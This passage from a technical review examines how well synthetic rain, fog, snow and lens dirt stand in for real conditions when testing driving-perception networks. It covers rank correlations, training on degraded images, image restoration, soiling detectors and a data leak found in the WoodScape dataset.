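- **Appearance:** people cannot tell its images from real ones.
- **Ranking:** it puts networks in the same order as real weather does.
- **Errors:** it makes a network fail on the same objects, in the same places, as real weather does.

A test can use realistic images and still rank networks wrongly. Suppose a generator produces rain that looks perfect but is always light. Judges would accept every image, because each one looks like real light rain. If two detectors perform equally well in light rain but only one copes with a downpour, the test would score them equally despite a large difference in how they would perform on the road. The judges cannot notice the problem because they assess one image at a time, and heavy rain is missing from the collection as a whole.

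Networks also respond to details that people don't notice. A faint regular texture in generated snow, for example, might reduce one network's accuracy and leave another's unchanged. Conversely, a test with plain grey rectangles, which look nothing like mud, might still rank networks correctly if performance depends mostly on how well each network recognises half-hidden objects.

A simulation can reproduce the ranking of networks in real weather, and even their scores, without reproducing their errors. Suppose network A misses 10% of road users and network B misses 20%, both in real fog and in simulated fog. If the networks miss distant cyclists in the real fog but nearby pedestrians in dark coats in the simulated fog, an engineer who relies on the simulation will work on detecting those pedestrians instead of the cyclists.

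### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of networks. The scores that *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement* lists for ACDC provide an example. The table below takes its five newest networks, all of which learned to segment streets from clear Cityscapes images, and ranks them in real fog and real rain:

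| Network | mIoU in fog | Rank | mIoU in rain | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFR | 83.7% | 1 | 74.2% | 2 | 1 |
| FADA | 80.2% | 2 | 75.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Rein | 79.5% | 3 | 72.5% | 3 | 0 |
| CMFormer | 77.8% | 4 | 67.6% | 5 | 1 |
| HGFormer | 69.9% | 5 | 72.0% | 4 | 1 |

Two pairs of neighbours swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8. With only five networks, though, chance alone would produce 0.8 or more about once in 15 tries, because 8 of the 120 possible orders agree with a given order at least this well.

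Many studies instead use Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. For the same five networks it is only 0.35, mainly because HGFormer scores far below the others in fog but close to them in rain. Pearson's correlation therefore does not directly measure whether two tests rank networks alike.

Both measures also depend on which networks are included. Adding the five older networks from the same source, published between 2018 and 2022, raises Spearman's correlation to 0.94 and Pearson's to 0.95. The older networks do worse than the newer ones in both fog and rain, and this difference between generations largely determines the result. A carmaker choosing between two current networks would learn little from these higher correlations, because a correlation is most informative when all the networks are realistic candidates for the same car.

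The ranking of detectors can also depend on the measure used. If detector A falls from 60% to 42% in rain and detector B from 45% to 36%, A is still the better detector in rain, but B has the smaller relative loss (20% against 30%). Hasan and Peng found that their networks ranked differently on clean accuracy, error on degraded images and relative loss. For choosing a camera system, the score in bad weather matters more than the relative loss, because a detector that is poor in clear weather can have a small relative loss and still be the worse one in bad weather.

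### Synthetic filters compared with ACDC

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared filters and real conditions directly. They took segmentation networks that had trained on clear Cityscapes images and tested each one on filtered Cityscapes images and on ACDC. Their list for Cityscapes has 26 combinations of network designs, ranging from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023). They used only the middle severity level, since earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. The table gives Pearson correlations between the two sets of mIoU scores:

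| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 filters | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that synthetic filters are a reliable substitute for real conditions in relative comparisons, and that researchers do not need to collect images outdoors. The average of all the filters does seem useful for a first selection among many networks. Its correlation of 0.759 with the real scores means that it accounts for about 58% (0.759²) of their variation.

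However, the conclusion is too broad to apply to individual kinds of weather. The fog filter accounts for only 12% of the variation in real fog. The brightness filter accounts for even less at night, which is unsurprising because it makes images lighter instead of darker. No filter matches rain, which matters most to many drivers, so there is no figure for it.

The results for fog and snow also show that how closely a simulation resembles real weather has little to do with how well it ranks the networks. A picture of frost laid over a street looks less like fog than the fog filter does, but it predicted the scores in real fog better. Agnihotri and colleagues note that the artificial snow looks different from real snow to a person, although it has the highest correlation of all. However, only 26 networks were tested. If they are treated as a random sample, the true correlation for the fog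 filter could lie between about 0 and 0.65, so frost's advantage may partly be chance.

The weak fog result comes from a filter that ignores distance, so it does not discredit simulators based on Koschmieder's law, which account for distance. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to extend their analysis to filters that take depth into account. Depth-based fog has a better physical basis, but this study has not tested how well results with it correlate with results in real fog.

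One thing missing from the evidence, even where the correlation is high, is a baseline. Good networks tend to do well in most conditions, so clean scores might predict bad-weather scores just as well as the filters do. The dirty-glass tests of Park and colleagues suggest this is a real possibility. Five of their networks (SoMA, Rein, DAFormer, Mask2Former and VMamba) rank almost the same through clean glass as through mud directly on the lens. Only DAFormer and Mask2Former swap places, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9. A synthetic test is worth running for its ranking only if it predicts the bad-weather ranking better than clean scores do. Hasan and Peng found clean accuracy an unreliable guide in crowd counting, so the answer may depend on the task.

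A correlation also does not measure the size of the loss, and an approval test needs simulated scores to match real ones in value as well as in order. Suppose three networks score 70%, 60% and 50% in real fog and 80%, 75% and 72% in simulated fog. The simulation ranks them correctly, but with a pass mark of 65%, all three pass in simulated fog and only one passes in real fog.

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) trained software to distinguish clean images from degraded ones, and it did much better on synthetic degradation than on real bad weather. Its score was the probability that it would give a randomly chosen degraded image a higher warning value than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 50%. On KITTI street images with synthetic filters, it scored 94% at the mildest level and 99% at the strongest. On real photographs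 from another driving dataset, it scored 79% for heavy rain, 77% for dense fog and 69% for heavy snow.

The monitor thus recognised even the mildest filters more reliably than heavy real snow. Part of the gap may be due to the test itself. The filtered images show the same streets as the clean ones, whereas the snowy photographs show different streets, which adds variation unrelated to weather. The filters included noise, blur and compression as well as weather. Even so, a developer who had seen only the synthetic results would have greatly overestimated how well the monitor works on a snowy road.

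### The same errors in the same places

To compare errors, a tester needs the same scene in clear weather, real fog and simulated fog. The tester can then measure how much the errors overlap using intersection over union, as in segmentation. Suppose the scenes contain 50 pedestrians, and a detector misses 10 in real fog and 10 in simulated fog. If 8 of the missed pedestrians are the same, the overlap is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8) = 0.67. If only 2 are the same, it is 2/18 = 0.11, about what would be expected by chance. The miss rate is 20% in every case, so a tester could not use it to distinguish a good simulation from a bad one.

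The synthetic rain of CascadeRS showed signs of such a mismatch, since its opposite errors for small and large objects cancelled out in the overall score. Snow probably causes a similar problem. According to Li and colleagues, typical mistakes in real weather are confusing snow-covered pavements with the ground beside them and wet pavements with the road. A filter that adds flakes to a summer street leaves the kerb and the colour of the pavement largely visible, so it is unlikely to cause such mistakes. The snow filter can therefore rank networks well, as its correlation of 0.867 suggests, without revealing that a car might mistake a pavement for part of the road.

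ACDC allows a rough version of the comparison. A tester could add synthetic fog to the clear photograph of a place and check whether a network then mislabels the same poles, signs and kerbs as in the real foggy photograph. The tester would have to leave out cars and pedestrians, because they move between the two visits. Park and colleagues note that real-weather datasets of this kind also lack pixel-level alignment between the clear and degraded views. The tester would therefore have to allow some difference in position when comparing errors at thin objects. The fixed cameras in the competition that Xu and colleagues entered avoid most of the alignment problem.

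Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect simulation, because real fog varies from moment to moment and from day to day. The overlap between a network's errors on two real photographs of the same place in similar fog would indicate how much to expect. If that overlap is only 0.7, a simulation that reaches 0.65 is already close to the limit.

### The dispute over generated dirt

The same distinctions help with a disagreement about lens soiling. Uřičář and colleagues report that human judges could seldom tell their generated dirt from real dirt, but Park and colleagues call its optical effects unrealistic.

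Both can be right, because the judges assessed appearance and the criticism concerns optics. The judges' verdict is good evidence that the images look plausible, contrary to the charge that they are obviously fake. It is not evidence that the dirt lowers a network's accuracy by the right amount, though Park and colleagues do not show that it fails to do so. Dirt with slightly wrong optics could still rank networks correctly, as the unconvincing snow filter does.

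The CLP dataset could help show whether generated mud affects networks in the same way as real mud. Researchers would first have to mark the real mud in the photographs, because the dataset has no soiling masks. They could then add generated mud to the clean photographs, with the same coverage and positions, and run the same eight networks again. Spearman's correlation would show whether the networks rank in the same order with both kinds of mud, the average scores would show whether accuracy falls by the same amount, and the overlap of mislabelled pixels would show whether the networks fail in the same places. A poor match would count against using the generated mud for this type of camera. Fisheye lenses would need a separate test, because the same mud casts a different shadow in their images.

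## Training on degraded images and restoring them

Researchers can use synthetic dirt and weather for training as well as testing. One remedy is to add the degraded images to the recognition network's training data. The other is image restoration, which keeps that network unchanged and trains a second one to recover the clean image before recognition.

### Adding degraded copies to the training set

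A copy of an image with added rain or mud keeps the original's labels, so retraining needs no new ones. The developer still has to decide what kind of rain or mud to add.

Volk, Müller and colleagues, in *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations*, made this choice with an automatic search. Their study is now mainly of historical interest, since it used the old detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. It went as follows:

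1. They trained both detectors on 6,800 clear images from KITTI.
2. They added falling rain and windscreen drops to 468 other images, using the methods of Hospach, von Bernuth and their colleagues. The search covered nine rainfall rates from 0 to 80 mm per hour, five rain angles and eight brightness levels, or 360 combinations.
3. They identified the settings that did the most harm, which were rain above 30 mm per hour and images darker than the original.
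4. They made one rainy copy of every training image, with random settings from roughly this harmful range, and retrained the detectors on all 13,600 images.

In the worst combination, Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 50.4% to 2.9% and YOLOv3's from 48.4% to 0.2%. Both drops occurred in the heaviest rain at a quarter of the normal brightness, so rain alone did not cause them.

The final test used 2,062 real photographs of heavy rain, taken from test drives and dashcam videos. For comparison, the team also trained on images with Gaussian noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel at random and looks nothing like rain. The scores are average precision:

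| Added training images | Faster R-CNN, real rain | YOLOv3, real rain | Faster R-CNN, clear | YOLOv3, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 5.2% | 50.4% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 10.2% | 10.3% | 51.0% | 45.5% |
| Synthetic rain | 11.9% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 47.8% |

Synthetic rain helped most, but Gaussian noise achieved 62% of that gain for Faster R-CNN and 70% for YOLOv3, so a disturbance doesn't have to look like rain to be useful. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not help. In real rain, it left Faster R-CNN's score almost unchanged at 7.6% and lowered YOLOv3's to 3.4%. Even the best score was very low, partly because a predicted box had to overlap the true one by 70% to count as correct.

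A recent experiment with fog looks far more successful. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) used the CARLA simulator to produce the same driving scenes in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. A YOLOv8 detector trained on clear images had an mAP@50 of 69.2% in clear air, but this fell to 56.1%, 45.9% and 27.2% as the fog thickened. Detectors trained on foggy images reached 69.3%, 71.6% and 64.7% at the same visibilities.

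Surprisingly, one detector did better in moderate fog than another did in clear air. Panwar and colleagues point out that their labels cover only vehicles within 100 m, so moderate fog hides the distracting background but few of the labelled vehicles. The conditions were also ideal, because the same formula generated the training and test fog and each fog density had its own detector. Training on a mixture is more practical, since the fog density on a drive can't be known in advance. In the team's separate tests of three-dimensional detection, mixtures gave the best mAP in five of six comparisons.

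The gains are smaller in real weather. Retraining on rendered rain recovered only part of the lost performance on real nuScenes photographs, and CascadeRS images did not clearly improve detection. Generated mud helped networks find real mud, but it has been shown to improve recognition of the street only in tests that also used generated mud. Near-complete recovery on synthetic test images is therefore weak evidence of performance on the road.

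### Accuracy on clean images

How much accuracy a network loses in clear conditions depends largely on whether the clean images stay in the training set. Uřičář and colleagues trained one network only on soiled versions of the images, and it lost 4.5 points of mIoU on clean WoodScape images. Volk's team kept the originals, and their network lost about half a point of average precision.

Training on real bad-weather images may also improve accuracy in clear weather. According to *ACDC*, the segmentation network HRNet scored 80.4% on Cityscapes after training on Cityscapes alone and 81.2% after training on both Cityscapes and ACDC. Panwar's team did not test its fog-trained detectors in clear air, so it is unknown whether fog training made them less accurate there.

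Accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to which synthetic weather to use. Tijink and colleagues compared two kinds of synthetic rain, each making up 9% of SegFormer's training images:

| Training images | Clean Cityscapes (mIoU) | Real rain in ACDC (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 68.1% | 42.6% |
| With Cityscapes-Rain, an older simulation | 68.9% | 38.8% |
| With CascadeRS | 66.8% | 42.7% |

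The older simulation gave the best score on clean images but the worst in real rain, so a developer who checked only the clean score would have chosen it.

### What label to give a hidden area

Degraded copies keep the original labels, even for parts of the scene that are no longer visible. If opaque mud covers a patch of road, the developer can keep the label "road" or change it to "unknown".

Using the true class as the label for an area hidden by dirt teaches the network to guess. Suppose that, across the training images, the area behind a certain lump of mud is road 85% of the time, a car 10% and a pedestrian 5%, and that the surroundings give no clue as to which it is. The usual penalty is −log(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The average penalty is lowest if the network outputs these same shares, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Road then always has the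 highest probability, so the network labels the area as road every time, which is right in 85% of cases but misses every car and pedestrian.

Labeling hidden pixels "unknown" teaches the network to abstain, and the vehicle's planning software can treat the area as possibly occupied. A third option is to leave these pixels out of the penalty. The network then gets no guidance there but still outputs some class, so it does not learn to abstain.

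Ordinary scores reward a network for guessing at what the image does not clearly show. The annotators of *ACDC* first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather photograph, then used a clear photograph of the same place and the surrounding video to fill in or correct the rest. A network therefore gets full credit for correctly guessing "road" where the annotators could not see the road at first.

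The dataset also comes with a score that takes into account the network's confidence in each pixel. A pixel with confidence below a chosen threshold counts as an abstention, which raises the score if the annotators needed the extra images for that pixel and lowers it otherwise. The final score is the average over many thresholds.

DeepLabV3+ scored 70.0% with confidence set to full at every pixel. Using the annotators' record of unclear pixels as the confidence raised the overall score to 73.3% and the night score from 59.2% to 67.1%. Using the network's highest class probability, the obvious choice, gave an overall score of 67.8%, lower than with full confidence everywhere. Newer networks may do better, but a developer would have to check.

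Labelling the area behind thin dust as "unknown" also teaches the network to ignore objects that it could have recognised. A sensible compromise would be to keep the true class behind transparent and semi-transparent soiling and use "unknown" only behind opaque soiling. This is easy with synthetic images, because the label can change to "unknown" automatically wherever the soiling mask exceeds a chosen value.

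### Removing raindrops

A restoration network trains on clean-soiled pairs. It receives the soiled image and outputs an estimate of the clean one, and training adjusts it to reduce the difference between the two. Developers usually report the result as PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log10(255 / typical error)

The typical error is the root mean square difference in brightness. An error of 25.5 levels gives 20 dB and an error of 2.55 levels gives 40 dB, so a higher decibel value is better.

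In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019) recorded real pairs of images with and without water drops in moving traffic. They mounted two cameras 29 mm apart behind a two-part chamber, sprayed water into one half and kept the other dry. From about 50,000 pairs recorded around Oxford, they selected 4,818. Their network raised the PSNR of images with real drops from 13.0 to 22.8 dB.

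Hao and colleagues trained a system of three networks on their photorealistic dataset of rendered drops, posted online in September 2026 although the work dates from 2019. The first network finds the drops, the second reconstructs the areas behind them, and the third smooths the result. During reconstruction, an error inside a drop counts 20 times as much as one outside. The complete system reached 41.3 dB on synthetic drops, against 37.8 dB for the best earlier method. Widening the detected drops slightly contributed 2 dB, because the first network tended to miss their edges.

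On a collection of real drops the order was reversed, with the new system scoring 30.2 dB and the earlier method 30.8 dB. For that test the team trained its system on the real collection, using rough masks made by subtracting one image of each pair from the other, so the result does not show that the rendered drops are unrealistic. The test therefore gives no figure for how well a network trained on the rendered drops removes real ones.

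Real raindrops remain difficult to remove from images. *NTIRE 2026 The Second Challenge on Day and Night Raindrop Removal* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a best result of 28.3 dB on 593 real images, a typical error of about 10 brightness levels. Several leading teams combined multiple pictures of the same scene with different drops, which is not possible with a single photograph from a car.

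At night, rain is visible mainly near lamps and headlights, so Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Nighttime Image Deraining via Learnable Color Space Transformation*, varied the strength of their synthetic rain with the local light. Their network reached 42.9 dB for falling streaks but only 33.9 dB for drops.

### Why restoration fails on unfamiliar rain

Networks that almost perfectly remove the kind of rain they were trained on often leave other kinds untouched. Hu, You and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Generalization Problem of Low-level Vision Models*, traced this to what the networks learn. They added synthetic rain streaks to sets of between 8 and 30,000 small background images, trained networks to remove the streaks, and tested them on streaks generated by a different program.

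Networks trained on only eight backgrounds removed the unfamiliar rain. Those trained on 256 or more almost completely failed to remove it, and increasing the number to 30,000 did not help.

Hu and colleagues explain that a network can separate rain from scenery by learning what either one looks like, and that it learns whichever is easier. With few backgrounds, it learns the scenery and treats everything else as rain. With thousands of varied backgrounds and one family of streaks, the streaks are much easier to learn, so the network memorises them and ignores any that look different. This failure on unfamiliar streaks set in at 16 backgrounds when the training rain was nearly uniform, but only above 512 when it was very varied.

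A network trained on only eight pictures reproduces new scenery badly, so training on so few is not a practical solution. The measure of rain removal also overstates the network's performance, because it is based on how much the output differs from the rainy input where the streaks were, so damage to the image counts as removal. The better remedies are to vary the rain more or to start from a generative network already trained on ordinary images.

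The experiments used falling rain, but soiling datasets have the same imbalance. Blending a limited set of mud patterns into thousands of streets could teach a restoration network to recognise those patterns and little else. Adding more streets would not fix that, but adding more kinds of mud might.

### Thin veils and opaque mud

The blending formula shows what restoration can achieve. Solving it for the clean image gives:

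clean = (image − m × contaminant) / (1 − m)

If mud of brightness 60 covers a pixel with m = 0.5 and the camera records 130, the clean value is (130 − 30) / 0.5 = 200. Dividing by 1 − m also magnifies errors. Sensor noise of 2 brightness levels becomes 4 at m = 0.5, 20 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.98. At m = 1 the formula divides by zero, because the recorded pixel contains no information about the scene.

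Software can therefore recover a scene seen through a thin film, but it can only guess at what opaque mud hides. In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář and colleagues propose restoration for transparent soiling, where part of the scene is still visible. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) also describes restoration as difficult for opaque soiling.

When restoration software replaces mud in an image with invented road, the result can be more dangerous than the mud. A detector might flag a brown lump as suspicious, but nothing in the restored image marks the invented area as unreliable. Restoration software should therefore pass on the soiling mask with the cleaned image.

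Other views of a scene can supply real information about the areas hidden by drops on the lens. *DerainSplat* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from several rainy pictures and fills the hidden areas with colours from views in which they are visible. Cleaning each picture separately gave results that looked plausible individually but were inconsistent with each other.

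As a car moves, the scene shifts behind the dirt on the lens, so parts hidden in one frame can be visible in another. This works least well for objects straight ahead, which hardly move in the image, so the same patch of dirt can hide a distant pedestrian for many frames.

### Better images do not always mean better detection

PSNR averages over all pixels, while a detector may depend on only a few. In an image of 1280 by 960 pixels, making every pixel 40 levels brighter gives a PSNR of only 16 dB, even though every edge survives as long as no pixel exceeds the maximum brightness. Erasing a distant car of 10 by 10 pixels, with an error of 50 levels on each, gives 55 dB, a far better score.

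Panwar and colleagues measured both image quality and detection. They tried two dehazing methods. Dark Channel Prior, from 2009, needs no training and estimates the fog from the darkest values in each small area. DehazeFormer is a neural network from 2023, which they tested as published and after further training on their own foggy images. The table shows fog with a visibility of 100 m:

| Image given to the detector | PSNR | Structural similarity | mAP@50 |
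|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy | 12.9 dB | 0.71 | 45.9% |
| Dark Channel Prior | 12.9 dB | 0.64 | 55.7% |
| DehazeFormer as published | 14.3 dB | 0.74 | 50.1% |
| DehazeFormer after further training | 25.5 dB | 0.86 | 55.9% |
| Foggy, with a detector trained on fog | 12.9 dB | 0.71 | 71.6% |

The retrained DehazeFormer cut the typical error from 58 brightness levels to 14, yet detection was no better than with the older Dark Channel Prior. In light fog it was slightly worse, at 60.9% against 62.7%. Dark Channel Prior distorts colours and brightness but strongly increases contrast, which probably helps the detector find vehicle outlines. Training the detector on foggy images worked much better than any dehazing method.

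The opposite result comes from drops on the lens. Porav and colleagues also compared the two remedies, with IoU as the score (averaged over classes in the first row):

| Task | Clean | With drops | Network retrained on drops | Drops removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scene, synthetic drops | 69.2% | 40.5% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Road markings, real drops | 59.4% | 39.6% | 43.4% | 54.4% |

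Restoration outperformed retraining in both comparisons. *Rainy screens* also found that restoration had a large benefit, raising mIoU on wet images from 18% to 63%, but did not compare it with a retrained network.

The type of degradation may explain some of the disagreement. A drop spoils limited areas, which restoration can fill in from the clear scenery around them, while fog degrades everything far away. The age of the networks probably matters too. In CLP, restoration did not help the strong DINOv2 encoder, even though the contaminants included water drops.

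Gains from restoration are also smaller on real weather than on synthetic weather. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025), cleaning the images with the network ConvIR raised the mAP of a YOLOv10 detector by 29.4 points on synthetic haze (from 50.5% to 79.9%), but by only 3.5 points on real haze (from 42.6% to 46.1%). Restoration can also make results worse. In *Rain Removal in Traffic Surveillance* (2018), it improved the results for most traffic-camera recordings, but on one of them even the best method lowered the score by 44%.

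Training on degraded images is a better first choice in fog than restoring them, for a carmaker that can retrain its networks. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, reached the same conclusion for detecting drones, and found restoration most useful for detectors trained only on clean images. Restoration may therefore suit a carmaker that buys a detector it cannot change.

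Restoration also takes time on every frame, whereas retraining on degraded images adds no computation while the car is driving. Hao's system needed 70 milliseconds for an image of 256 by 512 pixels, while a camera recording 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds. Current processors are faster, but a car has several cameras that produce much larger images.

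## Detecting soiling while the vehicle drives

A soiling detector is software that uses the camera's own images to determine whether the lens is dirty at a given moment, which retraining and restoration do not do. It sends its results to the cleaning system, the perception software and the driver, and each needs different information.

The cleaning system has to detect whether there is enough removable dirt to justify a wash. The system described in *SoilingNet*, by Uřičář and colleagues, sprays warm water from a tank that has to be refilled. Perception software needs the location of the dirt and a measure of how much it hides, so that it can lower its confidence there and keep using the rest of the image. The car would lose cameras with a mostly clear view if it switched them off at the first sign of dirt, though that would be simpler. If the car still needs a driver, the driver mainly needs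 a warning that doesn't flicker on and off.

Relying on the clean part of an image can be risky because convolutional networks combine information from large areas of the image. Uřičář and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that nobody had studied how these networks respond to partial soiling.

A detector's classes also limit what its output can be used for. Bajpayee describes NVIDIA's ClearSightNet, which marks regions of the image as blocked or as having reduced visibility, and reports the share of the image affected. Blocked regions include both mud and areas overexposed by the sun, while reduced visibility includes both water drops and fog. The vehicle can use this output to decide how far to trust the image, but not whether to spray the lens with water, which removes mud but doesn't correct overexposure or clear fog.

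### From motion to tiles

An early approach relied on dirt staying in place while the scene moves. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Self-detection of optical contamination or occlusion in vehicle vision systems*, added up the differences between video frames to find regions that hardly changed. They then checked for the blurred edges of out-of-focus dirt. The method depends on motion, so it cannot check a car's cameras before the car sets off.

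A neural network can recognise dirt in a single image. *SoilingNet* does this for whole images and for tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. It shares its encoder, the part that extracts features from the image, with the car's existing object detection and segmentation, so it needs only a small additional decoder.

Accuracy on whole images was almost perfect, but only for familiar cameras. From the published counts, Bauer (2023), in *A Feature-based Approach for the Recognition of Image Quality Degradation*, calculated 99.9% when all four cameras supplied both training and test images. When the network trained only on front and rear cameras, accuracy on all four was 84.0%. If half of those test images came from the side cameras, and accuracy on the front and rear stayed at its usual 98.8%, the side cameras reached only about 69%. (Elsewhere, *SoilingNet* gives a detection rate of just 55% for soiled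 images and does not explain the difference.)

Bauer's own method calculates 20 statistics from a greyscale image, such as the mean and variance of its local contrast, and passes them to a simple classifier rather than a deep network. It reached 91.8% in the same kind of test with unfamiliar cameras, though on a smaller, public set of images.

### Coverage instead of a single label

*SoildNet* (Das, 2019) labels each tile with its dominant class, the one that occupies the most pixels. This can be misleading when a tile contains several classes. A tile that is 45% clear, 30% opaque and 25% semi-transparent is labelled "clear", although 55% of it is soiled. If every tile looked like this, a cleaning system that starts when most tiles are labelled soiled would never run.

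*TiledSoilingNet* avoids this by predicting the coverage of every class:

coverage = pixels of the class in the tile / all pixels in the tile

A 64-by-64 tile has 4,096 pixels. In the example, about 1,843 are clear, 1,229 opaque and 1,024 semi-transparent, so the correct output is 0.45 for clear, 0.30 for opaque, 0.25 for semi-transparent and 0 for transparent. A carmaker can then set its own rule, such as washing the lens when opaque coverage exceeds 20%.

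Das and colleagues report a typical error of about 0.1 for each class, so the network might estimate that a tile that is 45% clear is 35% or 55% clear. This figure slightly overstates the network's accuracy, because the rarer classes are absent from most tiles and a prediction near zero for them is usually right.

### The speed argument for tiles

Predicting tiles takes much less computation than labelling pixels. A 1280 by 768 image has 983,040 pixels but only 240 tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. Das and colleagues describe their coverage decoder as about ten times faster than an equivalent segmentation decoder.

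*SoildNet* also reduces the computation in the rest of the network. An ordinary convolution layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and filters of 5 by 5 pixels has 64 × 64 × 25 = 102,400 weights. If the channels are split into eight groups, each output uses only eight inputs, and the layer has 12,800 weights. The network then reorders the channels between layers so that information can pass from one group to another. It has 87,601 parameters and uses 0.67 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, compared with 24.19 billion for ResNet-10, a small standard network. Das designed it for a car chip that can perform about one trillion operations per second.

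Imprecise labels also matter less with tiles than with pixels. If an annotator draws a vertical edge of mud three pixels too far to the left, a network that labels pixels learns the wrong boundary, but the coverage of a tile 64 pixels wide changes by only 3/64, or about 5 percentage points.

The speed argument is weaker on more powerful hardware. ClearSightNet produces a mask for the whole image in about 1.3 milliseconds on the integrated graphics processor of NVIDIA's Xavier car computer. Processing images from four cameras at 30 frames per second would take 4 × 30 × 1.3 = 156 milliseconds of each second, or about 16% of the processor's time. Mud stays in place for minutes, so checking each camera once per second would often be enough and would take about 0.5%.

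Pixel labels suit the perception software better because they show whether a drop covers a particular pedestrian. *Ensemble-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) and *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* both label soiling this way. The second paper counts foam from the cleaning detergent as soiling, so a detector may report a dirty lens just after a wash.

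### What the WoodScape audit found

Most public research on soiling detection depends on WoodScape. Valeo collected 76,448 soiling images for *SoilingNet* but released only 5,000, divided into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. In 2025, Beránek and colleagues found a data leak in the released images. The images come in series of seven or eight consecutive frames from the same scene and camera, and frames from the same series appear in both the training and the test folder.

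If the images were divided at random, almost every test image has another frame from the same series in the training set. For a test frame from a series of eight, the chance that all seven others are also in the test set is about 0.2⁷, or roughly 1 in 78,000. This leakage is especially serious for soiling because dried mud covers the same pixels throughout a series. A network could score well by memorising the mask from a training frame, without learning to recognise new mud.

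The wrong, ambiguous and inconsistent labels described earlier are a separate problem. In many of the wrong ones, the annotation stops partway across the image.

Beránek and colleagues therefore made a new split, with 4,503 training and 497 test images, that never divides a series between the two sets. They trained nine segmentation networks, and the best, FPNet, labelled 94.0% of test pixels correctly. The other eight scored between 91.2% and 93.6%. These small differences are weak evidence that one network is better than another, because the test images come in series of seven or eight and so show only about 60 to 70 independent scenes.

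Removing the plainly wrong and ambiguous images from the training set left about 69% of its labelled pixels and hardly changed the accuracy. The strictest selection left only a third of the pixels, and most networks became less accurate. Beránek and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of data. However, their test set kept its original labels, so correct predictions could also have been counted as errors where the annotator had made a mistake.

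### Why 94.0% and 87.4% are hard to compare

Beránek and colleagues compare their result with 87.4% for *TiledSoilingNet* and conclude that segmentation is better, though they acknowledge that the comparison is indirect. The two figures come from different images. Das and colleagues collected 105,987 images for *TiledSoilingNet*, most of which are not public.

The older network also labels tiles, while a segmentation network labels pixels. According to *TiledSoilingNet*, the grid has 4 by 4 tiles, so each tile covers a sixteenth of the image. If a tile is half mud and half road, its single label is either right or wrong, whereas a segmentation network can get most of the pixels in the same area right. The audit describes the tiles as 4 by 4 pixels, which would make them almost as fine as pixel labels.

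Finally, the two tests have different mixes of classes. About 67% of the tiles in the older test were clean, but only 39% of the pixels in the public images are clear, so a detector that labeled everything clean would score about 67% on the first and about 39% on the second. Comparing the methods properly would require training both on the new split and converting the pixel labels into tile coverage.

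### What the leak implies for earlier results

Scores from networks that used both public folders are probably too high, but how much too high is unclear because Beránek and colleagues did not train the same network on the old and new splits. The leak could also distort rankings by favouring networks that memorise well.

It does not directly invalidate Valeo's own results, which come from larger datasets with separate splits, but those datasets may have the same problem. Das and colleagues took every 15th frame from recordings at 30 frames per second, so neighbouring images were only half a second apart. They kept the class proportions similar in each part of the split, but don't mention keeping each recording within one part. They also found that varying the training images with flips and colour changes lowered the validation score, and suspected that memorisation raised the score because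 the scenes varied so little. This would be expected if the validation images closely resembled the training images.

The leak also does not show that soiling detectors fail on new dirt. A more recent study has the images from other vehicles that are needed to test this.

### Measuring severity

A detector that reports only the soiled area treats a film of dust like a lump of mud. *A Static-to-Temporal Framework for Interpretable Camera Lens Soiling Severity Estimation*, published in *Sensors* in June 2026, combines opacity and position in one score and then steadies it over time. A network first predicts the coverage of the four classes in an 8 by 8 grid, and each tile gets a severity:

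tile severity = 0.15 × transparent + 0.50 × semi-transparent + 1.00 × opaque

The tile from the earlier example scores 0.50 × 0.25 + 1.00 × 0.30 = 0.425. A tile 55% covered by transparent dust has the same soiled area but scores only 0.15 × 0.55 ≈ 0.08.

The image's score then combines three averages of the tile severities:

score = 0.5 × plain average + 0.4 × centre-weighted average + 0.1 × average weighted towards the worst tiles

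If these averages are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.32. The last average also includes a discount for transparent soiling. A second branch of the network estimates the score directly from the image, and training keeps the two estimates close.

The main test used 50,458 video frames from hundreds of commercial trucks, none of which were in the training data. The frames form 522 short sequences, each with a severity level from 1 to 5 based on how degraded the view looks. The levels seem meaningful, since a detector found 89% of pedestrians at level 1, 82% at level 2 and 57% at level 3, although the last figure comes from only 64 images. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the predicted and labelled severity:

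| What the score includes | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Soiled area only | 0.32 |
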